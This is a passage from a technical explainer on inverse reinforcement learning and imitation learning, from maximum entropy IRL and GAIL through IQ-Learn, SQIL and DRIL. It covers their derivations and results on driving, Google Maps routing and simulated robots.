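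### Computing the gradient on a large map

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the learner's feature counts in two passes over the states. The backward pass starts at the destination and sums, for each state, the exponentiated rewards of all paths onward. Each action's probability is its share of this sum. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate how often the learner visits each state. Multiplying each state's features by its visit count and summing over the states gives the learner's feature counts. The gradient therefore depends on the learner's behaviour only through how often it visits each state.

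Other probabilistic models, such as the one used in Bayesian IRL, assign probabilities to single actions according to the best return available after each action. Ziebart and colleagues compare this approach with the maximum entropy model using three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road before splitting. The action-based model gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, because it divides the probability equally at each junction, and these probabilities change on the way back from B to A. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

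### When outcomes are random

With random transitions, the 2008 method is only an approximation and can overvalue actions. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or one worth −10. The backward pass averages the exponentials of these values, so it values the action at ln(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰), or about 9.3, almost as if the driver could choose the outcome.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, handle information that arrives step by step. Under their principle, an action can depend on what has already happened but not on luck still to come. For a Markov decision process, this leads to

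Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line averages the values themselves, so the gamble above is worth 0. The third line makes better actions exponentially more probable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that imitation still means matching feature expectations.

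### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, which covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They discarded about 30% of roughly 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end.

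| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for costs under which the demonstrated route is clearly better than the alternatives. This works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. Maximum entropy IRL outperformed the other models by a statistically significant margin, but it beat the action-based model by only one to two percentage points. All three learned models beat the fastest route on both measures. As a shortcut, the study compared each demonstrated route with a fixed set of reasonable routes instead of all possible ones.

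The same model can predict where a driver is going. Bayes' theorem converts the probability of the route given each destination into a probability for each destination, so a route that would be an unlikely way to reach the east of the city makes eastern destinations less probable.

### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a worldwide road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million recorded routes, and their largest reward model had 360 million parameters. Training the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor, with the work divided among many processors.

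IRL suits navigation because the same reward works for every destination. A full policy table would have to list the right turn at each junction for each destination, which multiplies its size by the number of states. Google can instead compute the rewards of all road segments once, store them, and find each requested route with an ordinary route-finding algorithm.

Maximum entropy IRL was slow at this scale and sometimes unstable, especially when rewards were close to zero. Its sum over all routes includes routes with loops, and it may be infinite. For example, if a driver can circle a block in two ways, each with a reward of −0.1, every extra lap multiplies the total weight of the routes by 2e^(−0.1), or about 1.8. Barnes and colleagues developed a compromise called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. For the first H steps away from the demonstrated route, the method includes every way to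 continue, as maximum entropy IRL does. After that, it assumes that the driver takes the best route. A horizon of 10 steps gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

Barnes and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if it matches the whole recorded route. Worldwide, the share of driving routes predicted correctly rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as scooters, tested only in selected cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a reported relative gain of 24.1%. The recordings came from people using Google's navigation, many of whom presumably followed the suggested route, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

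Most of this gain came from a more flexible reward model. In nine test cities, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of driving routes with a simple linear reward and 50.3% with a neural network plus a separate parameter for each road segment. With the larger model, maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% and Bayesian IRL 49.9%. Barnes and colleagues call the new algorithm's lead statistically significant, but they use a lenient threshold of p < 0.122.

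Some of the learned reward compensates for errors in the map rather than reflecting what drivers prefer. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a high reward for that segment, which improved the directions. A later post, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), reports improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

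### Rewards that vary from one occasion to the next

All these methods infer one fixed number for each state or action. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution instead, because the same action may yield a different reward each time. A cautious courier may prefer a road that always takes 20 minutes to one that takes 10 or 30 with equal probability, and average times cannot explain this choice because they are the same for both roads.

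Their method compares the whole distribution of the expert's returns with the learner's. It looks for a reward distribution under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. With F(z) for the probability of a return of at most z, it minimises the total violation of this condition,

∫ max(0, F_expert(z) − F_learner(z)) dz

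plus a penalty for moving far from a prior guess about the rewards. The learner's policy then maximises a measure of risk, in most of the experiments the average return in the worst 5% of cases, with a bonus for acting randomly.

In a small grid with one reliable and one uncertain goal, a risk-averse expert chose the reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The method located both goals and inferred that one was uncertain, whereas a Bayesian method that matched only averages did not detect the uncertainty. Wu and colleagues also applied their method to recordings of freely moving mice. The average rewards they inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward.

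On simulated robots with rare but severe failures, the method learned from 10 demonstrations without further access to the simulator. It scored 3,469 on a running robot, against 2,828 for behavioural cloning and 3,540 for the expert. On a hopping robot, it scored 886, against 346 for behavioural cloning and 892 for the expert. The experts in these tests were trained to avoid bad outcomes, which suits the method's assumptions. Wu and colleagues found that the exact risk measure matters little as long as it is not too far from the expert's attitude to risk, but someone has to choose the measure in advance. An expert who thought the uncertain goal gave less reward on average could produce the same 10 demonstrations, so the inferred uncertainty depends on the assumption that the expert dislikes risk.

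## How a learned reward makes a policy match the expert's state distribution

Maximum entropy IRL adjusts a reward until the learner's feature totals match the expert's. If every pair of state and action has its own feature, equal totals mean equal occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon proved more generally that reinforcement learning on a reward found by IRL produces the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, apart from the effect of a bonus for acting randomly. The limits that IRL places on the reward determine how closeness is measured.

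### A game between reward and policy

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are negative rewards. Written with rewards, and with occupancy measures that add up to 1, their version of IRL is a game over the quantity

L(π, r) = Σ d_E(s, a) r(s, a) − Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) − H(π) − ψ(r)

Here d_E and d_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. The entropy H(π) is the average of −ln π(a | s) over the states and actions the policy visits, so it is higher for more random policies. The regulariser ψ is a convex function that penalises some rewards more than others. IRL picks the reward for which the minimum of L over all policies is as large as possible. The expert therefore does well under this reward compared with every other policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that minimises L under the chosen reward.

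Suppose instead that the policy moves first. For a fixed policy, the most that any reward can achieve is

ψ*(d_E − d_π) = max over r of [ Σ (d_E − d_π) r − ψ(r) ]

This function, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. If the policy is chosen before the reward, the best policy minimises ψ*(d_E − d_π) − H(π), the gap minus a bonus for randomness. By the theorem, choosing the reward first leads to the same policy.

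The proof replaces policies with occupancy measures, which is possible because each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Any mixture of two valid occupancy measures is also valid, return is linear in them, and entropy is strictly concave, so L is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward. A minimax theorem then guarantees a saddle point, a pair (d*, r*) where d* minimises L given r* and r* maximises L given d*. IRL finds r*, and reinforcement learning on r* finds an occupancy measure that minimises L for that reward. Because entropy is strictly concave, this minimiser is unique, so it must be d*. Without the entropy term, several policies could be optimal for r*, and some of them might not match the expert.

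### The reward as a price

If ψ is constant, the reward can magnify any gap between d_π and d_E without limit, so the learned policy has the highest entropy possible subject to d_π = d_E for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon show that the rewards found by IRL are the Lagrange multipliers of these constraints. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty on violating a constraint, set so that the solution to the penalized problem satisfies the constraint.

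The road-and-ditch example shows how a learned reward works. Suppose γ = 0.99, the driver has no choice of action in the ditch, and the driver cares only about acting randomly. This driver swerves with probability 0.033 and spends 23% of discounted time on the road. It swerves less than half the time because it can no longer choose actions once it is in the ditch. If each step on the road also earns a reward of 0.069 and the ditch earns nothing, the best policy swerves with probability 0.001 and spends 91% of discounted time on the road, exactly like the expert.

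Maximum entropy IRL adjusts the reward step by step, raising it wherever the expert spends more time than the learner. This method, known in optimisation theory as dual ascent, is slow because every adjustment requires a complete round of reinforcement learning.

### What the regulariser does

Exact matching is a poor goal when the expert's occupancy measure is estimated from a finite set of recordings, because it would forbid every state-action pair missing from the recordings. It would also impose one constraint per pair, which is too many to handle. The regulariser solves both problems by limiting how strongly a difference between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures can affect the reward.

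Different limits produce different distances. Ho and Ermon show that feature matching is one case, and Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, list three others:

| Limit on the reward | Distance that the policy minimises |
|---|---|
| None | Exact matching required |
| Weighted sum of features, weights of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between feature expectations |
| Between −R and R | 2R × total variation distance |
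| Changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs | K × Wasserstein distance |
| Penalty of α r², averaged over the expert's visits | Chi-squared divergence / 4α |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so a near miss counts for less than a wide one. The last row follows from a short calculation. For each pair of state and action, the reward maximises (d_E − d_π) r − α d_E r². Setting the derivative to zero gives

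r = (1 − d_π/d_E) / 2α

and substituting this back gives χ²(learner‖expert)/4α. With α = ½ and the two drivers from before, the road earns 0.8 and the ditch −8.2, because the learner is in the ditch nine times as much as the expert.

If the allowed class of rewards is too narrow to include one that explains the expert's behaviour well, a policy can do as well as the expert under every allowed reward and still behave quite differently.

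### Why closeness protects the return

The total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It limits how much worse a learner can do. Multiply a policy's expected return by 1 − γ, so that it becomes the average reward Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). If every reward lies between −R and R, then

|Σ d_E r − Σ d_π r| ≤ R Σ |d_E − d_π| = 2R × TV(d_E, d_π)

This holds for every reward in that range, including the expert's unknown one. The total variation distance between the two drivers' state distributions is 0.74. If the reward is 1 on the road and −1 in the ditch, their normalised returns are 0.82 and −0.66. The difference is 1.48, which equals the limit.

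The guarantee is weak if one rare accident is a thousand times as bad as anything else that can happen, because R then has to be large enough to cover it, and a distance of 0.01 no longer rules out a large loss. The bound also applies to the expert's true occupancy measure, but an algorithm can only compare the learner with recordings of the expert.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon wanted a method that uses a flexible reward but avoids solving a whole reinforcement learning problem for each reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which a program learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool a classifier. In GAIL, the classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair of state and action comes from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

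1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise ln D on the expert's pairs and ln(1 − D) on the policy's pairs.
3. Use −ln(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward and improve the policy by one small step.

Ho and Ermon limit the size of each policy update with trust region policy optimisation, which keeps the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities small. They label the two classes the other way round, but the reward is the same.

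For a fixed policy, the best discriminator maximises d_E ln D + d_π ln(1 − D) for each pair. Setting the derivative d_E/D − d_π/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = d_E / (d_E + d_π)

and the reward becomes ln(1 + d_E/d_π). It is high where the expert goes more often than the policy. A discriminator that saw only the states of the two drivers would reward the road with 1.86 per step and the ditch with 0.10.

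Substituting the best discriminator into its objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus a constant. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of d_E and d_π from their average. GAIL therefore minimises a distance of the kind the theorem describes. Its regulariser allows any positive reward function but heavily penalises those that give the expert's state-action pairs values close to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between d_E and d_π is at most the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a small divergence also limits how far the policy's return can fall below the expert's.

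### Results with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained experts on the true rewards and gave the learner demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The table shows average returns on three tasks in which a body has to run and on Reacher, in which an arm has to touch a target.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
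|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-Cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | not tested | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | not tested | −8.3 | −4.1 |

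GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every setting. Feature matching did worse on Ant than a random policy, which scores −70, so its fixed features apparently lacked something essential for walking on four legs. Cloning did best on Reacher, perhaps because errors have little time to compound in a short reaching movement. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse on Reacher than a random policy, which scores −43.

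GAIL needs few demonstrations but many simulator steps. It used 25 million steps on Half-Cheetah and Ant and 75 million on Humanoid, roughly as many as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to reduce the number of steps.

### How the choice of divergence changes behaviour

When the discriminator D is optimal, ln(D/(1 − D)) equals ln(d_E/d_π), so the discriminator can be used with divergences other than Jensen–Shannon. KL, chi-squared, total variation and Jensen–Shannon are all f-divergences. *f-IRL* (2020) gives their general form, Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0, and derives a gradient for matching the state distribution alone.

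Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the rewards that different divergences imply. AIRL, a relative of GAIL, minimizes KL(learner‖expert) with the reward ln(d_E/d_π). To minimize KL(expert‖learner), they propose the reward −(d_E/d_π) ln(d_E/d_π) and call the method FAIRL. They write GAIL's reward as ln D, a common alternative to −ln(1 − D).

| Expert's visits relative to the learner's | AIRL | GAIL, ln D | GAIL, −ln(1 − D) | FAIRL |
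|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.3 | −0.1 | 2.4 | −23 |
| Equal | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A third as many | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A hundredth as many | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

AIRL's reward draws the policy toward states it visits less often than the expert does and away from states it visits more often. GAIL's ln D mainly drives the policy away from states it visits too often. FAIRL's reward slightly favours states the policy already visits too often and severely penalises states it visits too rarely. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret this as making the policy cover the expert's distribution from the outside in.

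Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning with two adversarial imitation methods, AIRL and FAIRL, to find out why adversarial imitation does better. The reason might be that it matches states as well as actions, or that it uses a different direction of KL divergence. With four demonstrations on Half-Cheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. On Ant, the scores were 82, 6,024 and 6,607. FAIRL uses the same direction as cloning but scored far higher, so the researchers conclude that matching states explains the gain.

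FAIRL is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The average of its reward equals −KL(expert‖learner), but the policy update treats the discriminator as fixed. With the discriminator fixed, the reward whose gradient reduces the divergence is d_E/d_π, which is highest where FAIRL's reward is lowest. DAgger is better evidence, since it also uses cloning's direction of KL but trains on states the learner reaches. With the same expert data as the 32-demonstration runs, it scored 8,418 on Half-Cheetah and 6,978 on Ant, close to both adversarial methods.

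The direction of the KL divergence may matter more when experts solve a task in several ways. If half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages the two will hit the obstacle. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that cloning and GAIL often interpolate between such alternatives. They recommend KL(learner‖expert), which lets the learner settle on one of them. Ghasemipour and colleagues could not test this in their experiments because their experts did not solve a task in several ways.

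The target distribution does not have to come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push an object using only points and lines that a short script drew in space. The arm learned to push, but it performed much worse than one trained on the task's usual reward.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

A discriminator compares the expert only with the current policy, so its reward can become misleading as soon as the policy changes. In the toy example, the best policy for rewards of 1.86 on the road and 0.10 in the ditch never swerves, but the expert spends 9% of discounted time in the ditch. Because only the expert would then visit the ditch, a new discriminator would give it unlimited reward. The road would earn only 0.65, so the best policy for the new rewards would drive straight into the ditch.

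Small policy steps dampen these swings but make training sensitive to the balance between the two networks. Practitioners penalise the discriminator's gradient, use special optimisers and tune carefully. The final reward is also of little use. Without an entropy bonus, which most of Ho and Ermon's experiments omitted, D is ½ everywhere when the policy matches the expert perfectly, so every action earns the same reward.

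### IQ-Learn: one function instead of two opponents

Garg and colleagues remove the opponent. In the maximum causal entropy model, the function Q(s, a) determines both V(s), the logarithm of a sum over actions, and the best policy. Rearranging the definition of Q also gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Any choice of Q therefore comes with both a reward and the best policy for that reward. IQ-Learn puts both into the game and searches over Q alone. With the chi-squared penalty, it maximises

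Σ d_E(s, a) (r(s, a) − α r(s, a)²) − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term favours rewards under which the expert does well, and the second subtracts the value the best policy could get starting from state s₀. The objective is concave in Q when Q is a table, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored close to or slightly above the expert on all five running tasks that Garg and colleagues tried. On Humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its inferred rewards correlated 0.99 with the true ones.

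In practice, the simplification is less complete. When actions are continuous, the sum in V has no simple formula, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) adds that the objective can be highly nonsmooth and hard to optimise, which is why IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularising both the policy and Q. The reward also depends on the transitions, because the formula above contains the value of the next state. This is easier to handle when each action has one known outcome, so *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), which applies IQ-Learn to chip design, computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

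### Successor feature matching: a reward without a classifier

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. Among all rewards w·φ(s) whose weight vector w has limited length, the one that best separates the expert from the learner has w proportional to μ_E − μ(π), the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. The method can therefore compute the reward by subtraction instead of training a discriminator.

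The method trains a network to predict successor features, the discounted feature totals that will follow a given action. Multiplying these by the weights gives the value of the action, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher values. As the difference between the learner and the expert shrinks, so does the reward. The method also learns the features φ, and those that help to predict the next state worked best. If φ depends only on the state, the demonstrations don't need to include actions.

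Jain and colleagues gave each learner one demonstration on ten simulated control tasks. Their method's average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors', which included cloning, IQ-Learn and three adversarial methods that use only states. When they replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm with an older, weaker one, their method did about as well as before, while the adversarial methods got worse.

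The guarantee covers only rewards that the learned features can express, and nobody can directly check whether the expert's reward is one of them. The learner must still discover how to reach the expert's states. IQ-Learn did much worse here than in Garg and colleagues' experiments, which used different tasks. The ranking of methods also depends on tuning. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that either AIRL or FAIRL could outperform the other with enough tuning.

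### Trust Region IRL: correcting the reward after a small step

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go back to adjusting prices by dual ascent but avoid solving the whole reinforcement learning problem each time. They start with a reward r and a policy that is optimal for it, and first propose a large change to the reward:

r̃ = r + ε (β ln(d_E/d_π) − r)

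Here ε is the step size, and β sets the weight on matching the expert relative to randomness. The policy then improves under r̃, with a limit on its KL divergence from the old policy. η is the Lagrange multiplier for this limit.

The new policy is optimal for a reward between r and r̃, rather than for r̃ itself. Penalizing the KL divergence with weight η has the same effect as adding η ln π_old(a | s) to the reward and multiplying the entropy bonus by 1 + η. Because the old policy was optimal for r, ln π_old equals r plus terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Dividing the objective by 1 + η gives the reward (r̃ + ηr)/(1 + η), which is the proposed update with the smaller step size ε/(1 + η). The algorithm stores this corrected reward, so each round ends with a policy that is optimal for its reward, as in classical IRL, but requires only a local search.

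Diwan and colleagues tested the method on five standard running tasks and three tasks with simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, with 20 runs per task. Its average over the middle half of all scores was 2.4 times that of earlier methods. The trust region alone does not explain the gain, since GAIL did poorly with the same kind of policy update.

They also froze the final rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, which tests whether a reward describes the task or only corrects the last policy's mistakes. On a scale where the expert scores 1, new Half-Cheetah policies scored 0.70 with the trust region method's reward and 0.08 with AIRL's. On Hopper, AIRL scored higher than the trust region method during the original training (0.68 against 0.49), but new policies scored only 0.12 with AIRL's reward, compared with 0.36 with the trust region method's.

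The proof assumes exact values of d_E/d_π, which the method has to estimate. The variant that worked best also departs from the theory by limiting the policy's change in each state separately and using the largest resulting η. Training may not converge if the limit is too loose, and it takes very long if the limit is too tight.

### Discriminators that learn irrelevant cues

Trust region IRL still estimates the ratio d_E/d_π with a discriminator, which can separate expert from learner by details unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations to lift a red block. A version of GAIL that ended successful attempts early scored about 165 out of a possible 200. With two irrelevant blocks added, it scored about 30.

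The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the learner from any other arrangement, however well the learner lifted the red block. GAIL did much better when training episodes started from the demonstrated arrangements, which made this cue useless. This problem also comes from finite data. The demonstrations contain only 100 starting arrangements, and the policy cannot control where the blocks start, so it can never match the demonstrated distribution.

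The problem gets worse as the learner improves. A clumsy arm's movements are easy to tell from the expert's, but once the arm moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, and the reward no longer distinguishes good actions from bad ones. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that these differences can lead a policy to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

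Żołna and colleagues use images that contain no task behaviour, such as the first ten frames of every episode. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the learner's, it must be using irrelevant cues, so training reverses the discriminator's objective on these frames until it can no longer tell them apart. With this change, the arm scored about 180 despite the extra blocks. It also learned to lift the block when its gripper was a different colour from the one in the demonstrations. The method requires knowing which images contain no task behaviour, and it only stops the discriminator from using irrelevant cues that appear in those images.

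Held-out demonstrations can reveal the fault. Żołna and colleagues tested both discriminators on 25 demonstrations that were not used to train either one. The ordinary discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but scored the new ones below 0.5, classifying them as the learner's work. The corrected discriminator scored both sets about equally.

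## Fixed, state-only and mixed imitation rewards in robots and driving

Several methods avoid the instability of adversarial training by fixing the reward before reinforcement learning starts, and the simplest does not learn a reward.

### A reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner

In soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, give every demonstrated transition a reward of 1 and every transition that the learner collects a reward of 0. The learner keeps both in a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations. It then adjusts Q, which works as in the maximum causal entropy model, to reduce the squared error

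( Q(s, a) − r − γ V(s′) )²

Demonstrated actions end up with high values, and the term γV(s′) passes part of that value back to any action that leads towards a demonstrated state. A learner that has strayed from the demonstrated states therefore gains by returning to them. It can learn this before reaching any of them, because the demonstrations are already in the buffer.

The labels never change, but their average effect does. A pair of state and action that occurs in both halves of the batch has a label of 1 in one half and 0 in the other, and minimising the squared error averages them. If Q is a table, the effective reward is

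d_E / (d_E + d_B)

where d_B is the distribution of the learner's stored experience. GAIL's ideal discriminator would output the same number for the same data. With the two drivers' state distributions from the road-and-ditch example, the effective reward is 0.84 on the road and 0.10 in the ditch. SQIL therefore responds to how often the expert visits a state, even though nobody trains a discriminator. Reddy and colleagues have not proved that it matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations.

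They derive the constant reward from behavioural cloning. Since ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the cloning loss for one recorded step is V(s) − Q(s, a). Cloning alone ignores where actions lead, so they add a penalty λ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))² on the size of the reward that Q implies. Completing the square turns the sum, up to a constant, into

λ ( Q(s, a) − γV(s′) − 1/(2λ) )² + V(s) − γV(s′)

The first term is SQIL's error with a constant reward of 1/(2λ). If γ = 1, the other terms cancel along each run, except for the value of the starting state, which SQIL leaves out.

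Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on a racing game with image inputs. In one condition the car started at a right angle to the track, which never happened in the demonstrations.

| Average score | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car starts along the track | 698 | −66 | 704 | 704 |
| Car starts across the track | −45 | −97 | 375 | 480 |

The car trained by behavioral cloning tended to drive straight into the grass, while the car trained with SQIL turned back onto the road. GAIL did no better than random actions in either condition, probably because its discriminator failed to learn from images. The result is therefore stronger evidence about cloning than about adversarial imitation in general.

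In a moon-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time, GAIL 67% and cloning 7%. SQIL's success rate fell to 12% without the learner's own transitions and to 47% when transitions from random actions replaced them. Like DAgger, SQIL needs the learner to see the consequences of its own mistakes, but it doesn't need an expert to label them.

### A reward for familiar states and actions

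Random expert distillation rewards the learner for staying in familiar territory. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, start with a network f whose weights are random and never change. They train a second network g to reproduce f's outputs on the demonstrated pairs of state and action. The reward is

r(s, a) = exp( −σ ‖g(s, a) − f(s, a)‖² )

Because g was trained only on the expert's pairs, its errors are usually small near them and larger elsewhere. The researchers set σ so that most demonstrated pairs get a reward close to 1.

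This estimates the support of the expert's distribution, which is the set of state-action pairs the expert ever visits, and ignores how often the expert visits each one. If the expert occasionally tries every action in every state, the support includes every pair, and with enough data the reward is the same everywhere. The reward would also be the same everywhere if g learned to copy f perfectly, but Wang and colleagues did not see this happen with ordinary training.

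The method was tested on a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles on a straight three-lane track, using one demonstration by a human driver. Over five runs, the car covered an average distance of 4,825 out of 7,485 before a collision, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 795 for GAIL. Part of the gain may come from an extra penalty for ending an episode far from familiar states, such as in a crash. Cloning and GAIL did not have this penalty.

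On Half-Cheetah and Ant, random expert distillation worked well only when it started from a cloned policy. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method may struggle if the learner starts far from the expert. A likely reason is that the exponential is close to zero in all unfamiliar states, so the reward gives the learner little direction. The 2025 method estimates the learner's distribution as well as the expert's to encourage exploration early in training. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that random expert distillation also has trouble when there are too few demonstrations.

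### A penalty where cloned policies disagree

Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) detects unfamiliar states by comparing several cloned policies. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, train five policies on different random resamples of the demonstrations. The policies tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree where they have little. The reward is

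r(s, a) = +1 if Var[πᵢ(a | s)] ≤ q, and −1 otherwise

where the variance is taken over the five policies and q is a high percentile of the variance on the demonstrations, the 98th in their experiments. Training alternates between reinforcement learning on this reward and ordinary cloning on the demonstrations. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that DRIL models only the probability of an action given the state, whereas random expert distillation works with states and actions jointly.

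Brantley and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds to within ε,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + 3uκεT

with J, u and T as in DAgger's bound. The coefficient κ is a ratio, minimised over all sets of states. Its numerator is the most that any candidate policy can exceed the expert's visits to a state inside the set, as a multiple. Its denominator is the smallest disagreement between the cloned policies outside the set. In a three-state task where cloning's loss grows quadratically, the expert never visits the third state. With no data there, each cloned policy's action probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which has a variance of 1/12. No policy can visit the other two states more often than the expert does, so κ is at most 12 however long the task is, and the bound is linear in T.

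The proof needs the cloning term, and so did the experiments. With three demonstrations on each of three Atari games, the scores were:

| Training signal | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 257 | 3 | 690 |
| Disagreement only | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Cloning and raw variance | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| Cloning and ±1 reward | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |

### A driver who waits for ever

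A reward based only on which states the expert visited can fail to penalize a policy that sits still. Suppose a car starts at a junction, where at each step the expert waits with probability 0.1 and otherwise drives to the destination and stays there. A learner that waits at the junction forever is always in a state the expert visited, but it never reaches the destination.

A learner that waits at the junction and never drives on gets a reward close to 1 at every step from random expert distillation, because the demonstrations include waiting there. DRIL's disagreement reward is also +1, because with enough data all five cloned policies give waiting nearly the same probability, about 0.1. Neither reward distinguishes this learner from an expert who reaches the destination. DRIL's cloning term does, because the learner gives zero probability to driving on, which the expert usually does.

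The problem also shows up in SQIL's rewards. With γ = 0.99, the expert spends about 0.1% of discounted time waiting at the junction. Once the learner's stored experience contains only waiting, the effective reward for waiting is about 0.001, while the reward for driving on is still 1. A discriminator would make the same comparison.

Brantley and colleagues give a similar example, in which an expert moves along a chain of states and, at one of them, steps back 10% of the time. A policy that always steps back there cycles between two familiar states and never reaches the goal. Random expert distillation and DRIL without cloning score it about as highly as a policy that steps back 20% of the time and usually succeeds.

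### Disagreement on a race track

Training can still go wrong when it includes a cloning term. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) tests DRIL on a racing game with images and continuous steering. It compares learners that draw actions from a Gaussian distribution with learners that use a Beta distribution. The game clips the Gaussian actions to the allowed range, while the Beta actions always fall within it.

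| Learner and demonstrations | Cloning | DRIL, best checkpoint | DRIL, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 clipped | 30 | 322 | 39 |
| Gaussian, 20 clipped | 437 | 802 | 218 |
| Beta, 1 bounded | 161 | 200 | 99 |
| Beta, 20 bounded | 794 | 738 | 267 |

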